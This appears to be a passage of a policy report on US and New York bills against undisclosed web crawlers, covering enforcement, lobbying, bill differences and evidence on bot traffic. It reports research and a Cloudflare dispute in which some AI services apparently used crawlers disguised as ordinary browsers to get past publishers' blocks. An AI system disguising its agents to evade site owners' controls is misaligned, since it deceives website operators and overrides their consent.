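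Courts have so far let the FTC's contested cases proceed. Key Investment Group argued that the ticket law did not apply to it because it did not use bots. The US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), because the law applies to "any person" who gets around a ticket seller's controls and the word "bot" never appears in it. Senator Luján, now a sponsor of the Senate's Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, had joined a brief urging that reading. A court that took the same approach to the new bill would give more weight to its broad definitions than to its title or its sponsors' statements about AI scraping.

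The judge also rejected the argument that the ticket law was too vague to be constitutional. That ruling would be of limited help in defending the new bill, because ticket buyers can check their purchases against a limit posted on the website, but nobody posts the number of requests that would burden a site's commercial operation. A company that wanted to challenge the bill as too vague might have to wait until the FTC sued it. Koenig (2026) reports in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* that a Maryland judge dismissed a suit that ticket resellers had brought against the FTC, because they could make their constitutional arguments in the FTC's own case.

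The FTC and seven states have also sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster, accusing them of letting brokers harvest tickets and then profiting from the resale. Ticketmaster argued that it was not responsible for what brokers did, but Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, reports that the judge let the case proceed to the exchange of evidence. A similar case against an AI company that tolerated its suppliers' stealth bots would be harder, because the House bill has no clause on knowingly selling what others obtained unlawfully.

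Ticket brokers are also easier to find than scrapers. A buyer must give Ticketmaster an account name and a credit card number, and a broker must list the tickets for sale. The FTC could therefore allege that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six. In the newest case, *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026) describes purchases of millions of tickets, and WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) puts the alleged total at more than 18 million, resold for a gain of $120 million. A bot that only reads articles leaves no payment record with the publisher, and its operator may never show the articles to anyone outside the company.

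### Operators abroad

Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told AdExchanger that many of the bots come from Russia and China. The article gives no figures, and IP addresses are unreliable evidence of an operator's country because proxies can hide it. But if Coffey is right, the FTC would struggle to punish the operators of many of the bots that publishers complain about.

The FTC would first have to identify the bot's operator. It could demand records from American hosting, proxy and payment companies, but a foreign operator might use none of them. Publishers could not demand these records under the federal bill. New York's bill, which also lacks a private right of action, would let news organizations subpoena service providers without filing a lawsuit to identify a bot's operator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other civil-society groups oppose this subpoena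 power because a publisher would not have to show any misconduct or injury.

An American court would then need authority over the foreign company. Deliberately targeting American news sites might be enough to give the court that authority, but the bill has no provision on this. Even if the FTC won, it would have trouble collecting, because courts in one country generally do not enforce another country's penalties. An operator with no money, staff or customers in the United States could ignore the penalty and the injunction.

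Foreign workers are less of an obstacle to enforcement when an American company is in charge. Elite Events recruited many of its ticket buyers in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines. According to the complaint, one buyer in the Philippines received 20 proxy addresses on US networks so that her purchases would seem to come from America. The FTC sued the Georgia company and its owners, and did not need to pursue her.

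The same method could work against an American AI company that hired a scraping firm in another country, since the company would have caused the deployment. It would not work against a Chinese company that collected articles to train its own models and had no American partner. A foreign firm that scraped first and looked for American buyers later would also be difficult to stop. Coffey says the bots are "creating a reseller market". In that market, the seller who violated the law is out of reach, and the American buyer may not have caused the deployment.

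## Where did the bill come from, and how far has it got?

News publishers campaigned in several states for laws on undisclosed bots before the federal bill appeared. New York's legislature passed a closely related bill in June 2026, but by early December there was no report that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed or vetoed it. The two federal bills are at an early stage, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

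### Why publishers wanted a law

Publishers first tried blocking crawlers and charging them. According to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026), the share of the top 1,000 websites blocking GPTBot rose from 5% when OpenAI launched it in August 2023 to 35.7% a year later. In July 2025 Cloudflare launched a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access, and more than 80 media executives met in New York that month to discuss AI scraping. Blocking and charging work only if a site can tell that a visitor is a crawler and who sent it, and they give a company that doesn't want to pay a reason to disguise its bot.

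The bill probably has sponsors from both parties partly because legislators who disagree about copyright can still agree that bots should identify themselves. A disclosure requirement is less of a burden on AI companies than a requirement to pay would be. It also doesn't settle whether training a model on articles without permission infringes copyright, which publishers and AI companies are disputing in court.

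An earlier bill, the TRAIN Act, addresses what AI companies do with the content they collect. Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026, it would let copyright holders use subpoenas (legal demands for information) to find out whether their works are in a training dataset. It would do little for a website whose owner doesn't hold the copyright in what bots take, such as a forum of users' posts. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could also help such a site, because it concerns the bot's visit rather than the use of what it collects.

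Publishers want scrapers to get permission as well as disclose who they are. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 publishers demanded that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web into a public archive, stop scraping their sites without authorization. AI developers have used the archive for training. Common Crawl's crawler already identifies itself as CCBot, so the publishers' complaint is mainly about permission.

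### The bills in other states

The News/Media Alliance lists Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah among the states where legislators proposed "AI transparency legislation" in the year before the federal bill. None of them seems to have enacted a law on undisclosed crawlers. The group's release *First in the Nation Legislation* presents New York's vote in June 2026 as the first of its kind, and the group would have had good reason to celebrate an earlier success.

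Four of the five legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then. Utah's ended in March, and Nebraska's, Tennessee's and Missouri's ended by mid-May. Unpassed bills lapsed, so supporters would have to start again in 2027. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and its next one begins in January 2027.

However, "AI transparency" is a broad label that could include bills requiring developers to publish lists of their training data or label AI-written text. One of the five states may therefore have passed a law that the Alliance would count as AI transparency but that has nothing to do with bots.

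### New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York bill on April 16, 2026. The original text, shown next to the amended one in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026), protected only the websites of print and digital publications. The amended text added television, radio, cable and satellite outlets, and a separate section on what a crawler must disclose. Broadcasters and newspaper publishers lobbied for the bill. In a joint release, the New York News Publishers Association, the broadcasters and the Alliance noted that it covers content taken from broadcasters.

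The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), which has the same wording as the amended text, followed on May 8 at the request of Assemblymember Otis. The Senate's technology committee approved the bill 6 to 1 on May 21, and the full Senate passed it 60 to 1 on June 2. The Assembly passed it on June 5. It was the last bill the Assembly passed that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*.

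The vote shows that few legislators objected, but is weak evidence that they examined the details. The final vote came 50 days after the bill was introduced, in the rush at the end of the session. The two houses passed 759 bills in 2026. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for technology companies, sent the Assembly's speaker a letter of objection dated June 4, the day before the vote. NetChoice argued that the definitions would cover search indexing and cybersecurity scanning, and that a company could be liable without knowing it had done anything wrong.

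New York's bill still needed the governor's approval, and a crawler that makes the required disclosures could copy a whole news site without violating it. Bloomberg Government was therefore wrong to report in its headline that New York had banned scraping.

It is unclear whether the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) would make disclosure compulsory. It provides that a crawler visiting a covered news source "shall disclose its identity and purpose", but the next section defines a violation more narrowly, as deploying an undisclosed crawler in a manner that would burden a news outlet or cause it economic harm. PPC Land calls the disclosure rule an obligation that the state could enforce in court. A defendant could argue more convincingly that a harmless undisclosed visit is not a violation, because otherwise the condition about harm would serve no purpose.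 The House bill avoids this problem by putting its disclosure requirements in the definition of a stealth bot instead of stating them as a duty.

### Did the News/Media Alliance write the federal bill?

Feedbagel's *New York Senate Passes First-of-its-Kind Bill*, a summary of the Alliance's announcement, credits the Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association with leading the effort "to draft and promote" the New York bill.

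The evidence about the federal bill's origin is indirect and comes mostly from its wording. New York's bill defines a crawler as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses" a website. The House bill uses the same five verbs in the same order to define a bot. Both then list a crawler, spider, fetcher, client, user agent and AI agent, ending with "equivalent tool". Both also use the verbs "damage, impair or burden" and the phrase "valid and accurate user-agent string".

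The New York and House texts share too much wording to have been written independently. New York's came three months earlier, so the federal drafters probably either copied it or worked from the same model. Either way, the federal bill very likely contains language that the Alliance helped to write. The shared wording doesn't prove that the Alliance gave Laurel Lee's office a draft, since congressional staff could have copied New York's public text themselves. Trade groups often supply legislators with draft bills, and it would not be improper if the Alliance had done so.

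The shared origin helps explain why the federal definition of a bot is so broad. New York's bill protects only news outlets, so it matters less that its definition includes ordinary browsers. The House bill keeps nearly the same definition but protects every website. It also adds new language, including the prohibition on disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI and the phrase "technical or commercial operation".

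### The House bill's supporters

When Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the House bill on July 23, 2026, they already had a list of supporters. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) names 15 organizations, after allowing for Condé Nast, which appears twice:

- the News/Media Alliance and 11 publishers: Advance Local, Axel Springer US, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, McClatchy, Newsmax, News Corp, The New York Times, the Tampa Bay Times, USA TODAY Co and Vox Media;
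- Reddit, the discussion site;
- ASCRL, which collects licensing income for photographers and illustrators;
- Bria, a company that develops AI image generators.

The same announcement quotes the head of the Society of Composers & Lyricists in support. The list of supporters is politically broad, including both Newsmax and The New York Times, but most of them earn money from content that AI companies want, and some have ownership ties. Advance owns both Condé Nast and Advance Local, and was Reddit's largest shareholder when Reddit went public in 2024.

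Several supporters say they hope the bill will lead AI companies to pay for content. James Silverberg, who heads ASCRL, calls transparency the foundation of a working licensing market. The Alliance describes the bill as a first step toward "a functional marketplace for news content". An AI company has less reason to buy a licence if it can take the same articles unnoticed.

Bria is the only AI developer among the 15, which do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. Bria's chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, says the company is asking for the rule to apply to itself. Bria trains its models on licensed images, so disclosure would be a small burden for it and might be a much larger one for competitors that scrape the web. Its support suggests that the bill could suit some AI companies, but is weaker evidence that the industry wants the bill.

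The Alliance's case for the federal bill differed somewhat from its case for New York's. In its New York release, the Alliance focused on local newspapers and broadcasters that "unscrupulous tech companies" overwhelmed with bots. In its federal release, it also warns that many bots come from countries like China or Russia and create "national security and competitiveness vulnerabilities". Foushee's office published a version of Danielle Coffey's statement in which she says existing tools cannot stop "malicious foreign actors", but the Alliance's own version does not contain the word "foreign". The foreign-threat argument appeals to members of Congress who would hesitate to regulate American AI companies, although the bill would be hardest to enforce against operators abroad.

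### From the House to the Senate

The campaign then asked publishers across the country to contact Congress. In August, WNA News' *Support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) urged them to back the bill and called stealth bots a problem that "Iowa publishers know well". The News/Media Alliance set up a page of actions publishers could take, and local papers such as the San Saba News in Texas printed opinion pieces from the campaign. In September, more than 300 publishers took their case to Congress.

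Newspapers can argue for a bill on their own pages, an advantage few other industries have when they lobby. A representative may care more about what the local paper thinks than what a national trade group thinks. The Tampa Bay Times, one of the bill's supporters, is the largest newspaper in Lee's part of Florida. Many of the outlets reporting on the bill would benefit from it, so readers have reason to be careful with the coverage.

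Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced their bill on November 18. The same day, the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) announced that 131 organizations had signed a letter in support. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* describes the signatories as news publishers, other content businesses and technology companies from dozens of US states and countries. The letter thanks the two senators and asks their colleagues to formally add their names to the bill as cosponsors.

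The number of organizations is a better measure of how well the campaign is organized than of support in the Senate, where the bill will need 60 of the 100 votes if an opponent tries to block it.

### How the New York and House bills differ

The Alliance says New York's bill "functions similarly" to the federal one. The two bills take the same approach and share much of their wording, but they would protect different websites and give publishers different powers.

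| | New York's bill | H.R. 9915 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | News outlets that meet four tests, including 1,000 monthly users in New York | All websites and online services |
| What a bot must disclose to avoid being a stealth bot | The software's name and version, the company behind it, and every use the content could have | Its identity and purpose, including proposed uses of the content |
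| Harm required | Visits that would damage, impair or burden the outlet's operation, or otherwise cause economic harm | Visits reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden the site's technical or commercial operation; no harm required for disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI |
| Who may sue | New York's attorney general | The FTC and the states |
| Subpoenas to identify operators | News outlets can obtain them before any lawsuit | None for website owners |
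| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law |

New York's bill would protect many outlets outside New York. Besides having 1,000 monthly users in the state, an outlet must do work comparable to traditional journalism, spend substantially on original content, publish at least monthly, and have a process for correcting errors. A newspaper in London or Los Angeles could easily meet those tests. A crawler's operator usually cannot see how many New Yorkers read a site, so a cautious company would make the required disclosures to every news site it visits, wherever the site is based. New York's bill would not protect Reddit, online shops or hospitals, all of which the House bill would cover.

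The House bill requires a bot to disclose proposed uses, but New York's bill requires it to disclose all uses the content "could be used for". Someone could use a news article to train a model, write a history book or teach a language class, so no operator could list every possibility. A court would probably limit the clause to uses that the operator plans or can reasonably foresee. PPC Land expects arguments over whether the clause is too vague or impossible to comply with. If a court struck it down, another clause would keep the rest of the bill in force. The requirement to give a version number is easy to meet, since programs such as curl already send one.

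An attorney general could find either bill's harm condition easier to prove, depending on the facts. "Reasonably likely" in the House bill requires less certainty than "would" in New York's, but New York's covers any economic harm, such as lost licensing income.

Under New York's bill, the attorney general would not need to prove injury to any person. PPC Land considers this a significant departure from ordinary civil cases, although New York's consumer-protection laws often include such a clause. The state would not have to find a particular newspaper that had lost money, but it would still have to show that the crawler's visits were of a kind that would burden or harm a newspaper.

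The greatest practical difference for publishers is the subpoena power, which the House bill does not give them. A news outlet could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, and the clerk would have to sign it within a reasonable time. The service provider that received it would have to preserve relevant evidence and hand over any information it had that could identify the operator.

Residential proxies would make the subpoenas less useful. If a newspaper traced a bot to a home internet connection, the internet provider could identify the household, whose members might not know that anyone was using their connection. The newspaper would then need records from the proxy company. That company arguably counts as a service provider too, because the bill's definition covers firms that route traffic between points their users choose, but it might ignore the subpoena if it were based abroad.

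Either bill could carry the higher maximum penalty, depending on how a court counts violations. Suppose a stealth crawler visits one news site every day for 30 days. New York's maximum would be $450,000 if a court treated the crawl as one violation continuing for 30 days. The House bill's maximum would be $53,000 if a court counted one violation per website, or $1.59 million if it counted one per day.

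### Has Governor Hochul signed New York's bill?

As of early December 2026, there was no report that Hochul had signed or vetoed the bill, so it was probably still awaiting her decision. A six-month delay is normal in New York because the legislature holds most bills until the governor calls for them, and her ten-day deadline, which excludes Sundays, starts only when a bill arrives. PPC Land's timeline lists the crawler bill as going to the governor on June 5, but that is doubtful because Hochul would then have had to decide in June. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) describes a letter in which the groups were still asking her to reject the bill in August.

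On November 4, Governor Hochul still had 388 bills to decide on, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a release from the New York public-interest group NYPIRG. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that by November 23 she had signed another 40 and vetoed another 21. That left roughly 327, if she acted on no others in between.

Hochul will probably decide before the end of the year. In 2025 she acted on all but one of 856 bills before the holidays, according to City & State (2025). If she signs the crawler bill in December, it will take effect in March 2027.

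If Hochul signs the bill, the wording in the table might not stay in force for long. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and Clark counts at least five such deals among the 61 bills. The law firm Clark Hill (2026) predicted in June that Hochul would probably negotiate changes to the crawler bill if re-elected. She can also veto a bill and later sign a renegotiated version, which City & State reported as the plan for New York's medical aid in dying law. NetChoice's complaint about liability without knowledge and the civil-society groups' objection to the subpoenas would be obvious subjects for negotiation.

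In November Hochul vetoed another AI disclosure bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objected to an inflexible rule for all generative AI systems. She thought the rule might violate free-speech protections, because it would also apply to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill.

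The veto shows that a lopsided vote does not protect a bill, because the legislature had also passed that one almost unanimously. It also shows that Hochul takes arguments about compelled speech seriously, and a company could make them against a law requiring its crawler to state a purpose. But the veto is a poor guide to what she will decide about the crawler bill, which differs in ways that matter to her stated objection. The crawler bill would not put a warning on anyone's creative work, covers only visits to news outlets, and penalizes only undisclosed crawlers that would cause harm.

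### Would the federal bill create one national standard?

The Alliance says the House bill would "provide one common-sense standard for the entire United States". The bill would give every state the same minimum protection, but it would not preempt (displace) state laws on the same subject, so states could still add stricter rules. It also leaves other federal law in force.

If both bills became law, companies would have to comply with both. Suppose a crawler calls itself "ArticleFetcher/2.0" and links to a page that explains its purpose but does not name the company. The crawler could satisfy the House bill but would be a stealth crawler under New York's bill. Its operator would be liable in New York if the visits harmed a news outlet. New York's attorney general could also sue under both laws over the same crawl.

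A court could still find that federal law overrides a state rule if it were impossible to obey both, or if the state rule obstructed Congress's aim. The first argument would fail because a bot can satisfy both bills by making the fuller disclosure in New York's bill. The second would be difficult to make because a state that demands more disclosure is pursuing the same aim as Congress.

Many companies might adopt New York's requirements everywhere, since running one well-labelled bot is simpler than running a separate one for news sites. New York would then have set something close to a national standard, which another state could raise by requiring further details.

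Companies don't yet face a patchwork of state laws on stealth bots. The collection of state-level legislation that the Alliance describes consists of proposals and one bill that was still awaiting a governor's decision. The federal bill might reduce demand for more state bills, since legislators would have less reason to write one if their attorney general could already sue under federal law.

Congress could create a single national standard by adding a clause that bars states from setting their own rules. That might make the bill more attractive to AI companies, which would rather follow one law than 50. If New York's bill becomes law, the clause would deprive publishers of that law's subpoenas and its broader test of economic harm.

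A separate federal law might also preempt New York's bill. PPC Land notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI regulations, though its proposal did not specifically address web crawling. The New York bill applies to crawlers whether or not they involve AI, so whether a law based on the proposal would preempt it would depend on how Congress defined an AI regulation.

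### Where the federal bills stand

The House bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced, with Foushee and Bilirakis as its original cosponsors. The sponsors are well placed on that committee, since Lee is a member and Bilirakis chairs its subcommittee on commerce, which handles most bills about the FTC. Two months later, Brown found no hearing, vote or other action in the official record. That delay is ordinary for a bill introduced just before the August recess, but it also means the bill had not become a priority even for a subcommittee whose chairman supports it.

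Wicker and Luján were the Senate bill's only sponsors when it was announced, and a letter asking other senators to join them went out the same day. Senate bills that give the FTC new duties usually go to the Commerce Committee, where both men sit.

The Senate bill was introduced less than seven weeks before the end of the Congress. For either bill to become law in that time, both chambers would have to pass identical text and the president would have to sign it. Sponsors sometimes get smaller bills through in December by attaching them to a large one that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill. This would be hard for a bill that still leaves basic terms undefined and that civil-liberties groups oppose.

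If the bills lapse, a member of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. Wicker can do so in the Senate, since his term runs until January 2031. The terms of Luján and the three House sponsors end in January 2027, so each needed to win in November to return. Any other member can also sponsor the text, and publishers have already recruited members of both parties in both chambers.

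## How much harm do undisclosed bots do?

Undisclosed bots raise publishers' costs and distort their audience figures, but nobody has published a measurement of how much of this harm comes from them rather than from bots that identify themselves. Publishers' loss of readers to AI answers depends much less on undisclosed bots, because search engines and AI companies can collect the same articles with bots that identify themselves. Most figures in the campaign for the bill come from publishers or companies that sell bot protection.

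### Are bots more than half of web traffic?

When Rep. Laurel Lee introduced the House bill, her office claimed, without naming a source, that bots "now account for more than half of all global web traffic" and that malicious bot activity was growing at an alarming rate. The News/Media Alliance makes a similar claim and attributes it only to "researchers".

The most likely source of the sponsors' claim is an annual survey by Thales, a French technology group that sells bot protection under the Imperva brand. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts bots at 53% of the web traffic the company observed in 2025, and Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 51% for the year before. Thales also reports that malicious bots rose from 37% to 40% of traffic, which would explain the other half of the claim.

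Thales counts a bot as "bad" if it takes data, commits fraud or disrupts services, so the 40% includes scrapers but also programs that try out stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods. The remaining 13% is benign traffic, which for Thales includes search engines and AI crawlers. A crawler such as GPTBot would therefore usually count as benign, although many publishers block it. The bill is about bots that hide their identity, and Thales does not report what share of either group did so.

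Thales found that people still made up a clear majority of traffic on news sites, whose owners lead the campaign. People accounted for 63% of it, bad bots for 31% and benign bots for 6%.

Cloudflare counted bots as the source of 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that this figure covers only requests for the HTML file that holds a page's text and structure. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data for all web requests and found a bot share of about 35% for the third quarter of 2026.

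The two Cloudflare figures can both be right because a browser also requests a page's pictures and scripts, which a simple bot often skips. Suppose 100 people and 100 bots each open one page, and each person's browser makes 20 further requests. Bots then make half of the page requests but less than 5% of all requests (100 of 2,200).

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
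| Thales | All traffic it observed | 2025 | 53% |
| Thales | Traffic on news sites | 2025 | 37% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All web requests | Third quarter of 2026 | About 35% |

AI bots that companies could recognize made up a small part of this traffic. Cloudflare found that they averaged 4.2% of page requests in 2025. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of that year, up from one for every 50 two quarters earlier, Digiday reported. Much of the automated majority of traffic comes from older kinds of bot, or from bots whose purpose nobody has identified.

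### Why hidden bots are hard to count

A successfully disguised bot appears in the statistics as a person. Thales acknowledges that its AI figures cover only programs that identify themselves or set off a security control. It believes much more AI traffic goes unverified, but it has no way to measure it.

Better detection can also make bot traffic appear to grow. Thales reports that the AI bot requests it blocked each day rose from 2 million to 25 million over 2025, but it says in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year. Some of the increase may therefore come from bots that were already active.

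Detectors also misclassify people as bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed between 7% and 15% of real traffic. Errors of that size can greatly inflate bot counts. If a site has 900 human visitors and 100 hidden bots, and its filter catches 80 of the bots but also flags 10% of the people, it will report 170 bots, 90 of which are people.

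Researchers have tried to recognize AI agents by small technical details of their connections and browsers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes a test site that was open to the public from January to May 2026. The researchers found named crawlers, download tools and security scanners among its visitors, but none that clearly matched the agents they had studied. They had expected this, since most uninvited visitors to such a site are indexing and scanning bots. The results might be quite different for a busy newspaper's website.

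### Server load and cost

A request puts the same load on a server whether or not the bot gives its real name, but hiding can make that load harder to reduce.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots collecting material for AI. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the requests that took the most resources to serve. Popular pages take fewer resources because Wikimedia keeps copies in data centres close to readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. Wikimedia lets anyone reuse most of its content for free, so crawling can be a burden even where nobody is losing licence fees. The figures do not separate named bots from hidden ones.

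Publishers have offered less detail. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico and supports the bill, told AdExchanger that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs go to managing bots, an expense the company had not budgeted for. She gave no dollar amount. Her figure could include fees for filters as well as extra server capacity, and some of the spending may be on bots that identify themselves. Conan Gallaty, who runs the Tampa Bay Times, said unauthorized bots affect his company's ability to serve customers, and other publishers say readers have had trouble opening articles.

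In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analyzed 40 days of visits to 36 websites run by their university. Bots with recognizable names downloaded 16.7 gigabytes in early 2025. The crawler of the Chinese search engine Yisou downloaded about half of that, and GPTBot downloaded a quarter of a gigabyte. Visitors without a recognizable bot name downloaded another 46 gigabytes, but that group includes ordinary readers as well as hidden bots.

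Thales also found heavy crawling by AI bots it could recognize. About 4% of their crawling sessions triggered rules against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with requests, compared with about 0.5% of sessions by bots that fetch single pages for users. A session can trigger a rule without slowing the site, so these percentages are a better measure of aggressive behaviour than of damage.

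### Lost readers and licence fees

In a memo, Michael Gianaris, the New York bill's sponsor, blames stealth crawlers for "diverting readers away from the publishers' own websites", Bloomberg Government reports. AI answers probably do reduce publishers' readership, but the best evidence concerns Google, whose crawler identifies itself.

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access, cites these findings and notes that Pew does not claim the summaries caused the difference. Summaries may appear for different kinds of question. Even if they do reduce clicks, requiring Google's crawler to disclose its name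 would not change that, because the crawler already discloses it.

Blocking AI bots may not bring back lost readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The decline also appeared in a panel of human users, so it was not just a fall in bot visits. Some AI services evidently send readers to the sites they crawl, and a publisher has to weigh those visits against the ones it loses to AI services.

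Lost licence fees depend more on disguise, because publishers cannot negotiate with a bot operator they cannot identify. TollBit has catalogued nearly 40 scraping vendors that use methods such as residential proxies and false browser names, and says they charge up to $22.50 per thousand pages, or about two cents a page. These sales show that some customers will pay for access they might otherwise have to buy from publishers. TollBit sells licensing services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

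Publishers' losses are harder to estimate. The campaign's opinion piece in San Saba News describes a "multibillion-dollar reseller market" but gives no source for the figure. Even an accurate figure for the scraping industry would overstate publishers' losses, because the industry also collects prices, property listings and other data, and because some buyers would do without articles if they had to pay a publisher's price.

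### False audience figures

Distorted audience figures are the clearest example of harm caused by bots hiding what they are. A publisher can exclude bots that identify themselves from its statistics, but it will count a successfully disguised bot as a reader. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* describes publishers' concern that bot visits devalue the traffic figures they use to sell advertising.

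Hidden bots distort these figures mainly when they control a real browser. Audience counters and advertisements usually run as scripts in the visitor's browser, so a crawler that downloads only the text doesn't trigger them. According to Osmonbekov, the marketing firm Seer Interactive has warned clients that AI agents using browsers can inflate apparent engagement and distort measured visit lengths. An agent can have this effect even if nobody meant to disguise it.

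Inflated traffic figures may benefit a publisher at first, since advertisers pay for ads that no person saw. The publisher loses money when advertisers notice and pay less for all of its traffic, including real readers. It may also misjudge which articles people want to read.

Around May 2025, Wikimedia noticed a surge of apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil. After improving its bot detection, it concluded that many of these visits came from bots built to go unnoticed. In the corrected figures, human page views were down about 8% from a year earlier, a decline the bot traffic had hidden.

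The News/Media Alliance told MediaPost that deceptive bots make up more than half of the traffic on some publisher sites (*Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*). It expects disclosure to let publishers exclude these bots from their audience figures. The article doesn't name the sites or explain how the share was estimated. The claim could be true even though Thales found that bad bots average 31% of traffic on news sites, because some sites will be far above the average, but it doesn't describe news publishers in general.

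### Which AI services use disguised bots?

Researchers can sometimes identify a hidden bot by tracing where the content it collects ends up. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visitor different facts. One bot might read that a fictional woman came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from New York, its information had probably come from the first bot.

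The researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026 and got usable answers from 18. Six of them repeated facts that the sites had given only to visitors with ordinary browser names: Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Upstage's Solar and Reka. Kimi's answers matched facts given to visitors using eight different browser or app names, and the researchers inferred that it rotated through them, possibly to avoid detection. To rule out lucky guesses, they required at least two matching facts before linking a chatbot to a bot.

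This is better evidence than a traffic count because the content connects the visitor to the chatbot. It doesn't show who ran the bot, which could have been a supplier, whether anyone chose the browser name to deceive, or how many requests such bots make to real news sites.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova each returned only facts that the sites had given to its own company's named bots or to a search engine's crawler. By the researchers' count, 10 of the 18 chatbots drew on crawlers from Google, Microsoft or Brave, a smaller search company. Some of these arrangements were not public. A publisher might therefore have to drop out of a search engine's results to keep its articles out of a chatbot that never visits its site. This makes it less likely that naming bots will lead to licence fees, because an AI company can get some of the same material through search.

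#### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

Cloudflare based its August 2025 accusation against Perplexity on a test in which the AI search service answered questions about sites that had blocked its named crawlers. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's disguised crawler made 3 million to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 million to 25 million from the company's named bots.

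Perplexity's spokesman called the post a sales pitch and said the bot did not belong to the company. Perplexity then wrote that Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, because the software is acting for that person and is not building a collection of pages.

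Perplexity's reply casts more doubt on Cloudflare's traffic estimate than on its test. Many BrowserBase customers could send the same Chrome string, so Cloudflare might well have counted other companies' requests as Perplexity's. But that mistake would not explain how Perplexity answered questions about new sites that had blocked its named bots. The argument that the bot acts for a user is a reason to allow the visits, but it does not explain why the bot would use Chrome's name.

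In the 2026 experiment, Seiden and colleagues traced Perplexity's answers only to its named crawler and Google's. Perplexity may have changed its methods, but the experiment did not repeat Cloudflare's conditions. The researchers' sites admitted every bot for two months before blocking any, so Perplexity could collect the pages under its own name.

### Do named bots obey robots.txt?

Disclosure would let publishers control named bots with a text file, robots.txt, if the bots reliably obeyed it. The evidence that they do is mixed and varies greatly by company.

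*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports an early test of whether AI bots obey websites' bans. Researchers monitored two websites for six months from September 2024, one that banned all bots and one that banned AI crawlers by name. Six of the seven AI bots that visited obeyed. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator, TikTok's owner ByteDance, had not promised to obey such bans.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment on one busy university site in early 2025. They changed its robots.txt file every two weeks, first asking bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limiting most of them to one folder, and finally banning most of them completely. The table gives the percentage of each bot's activity that complied.

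| Bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | Complete ban |
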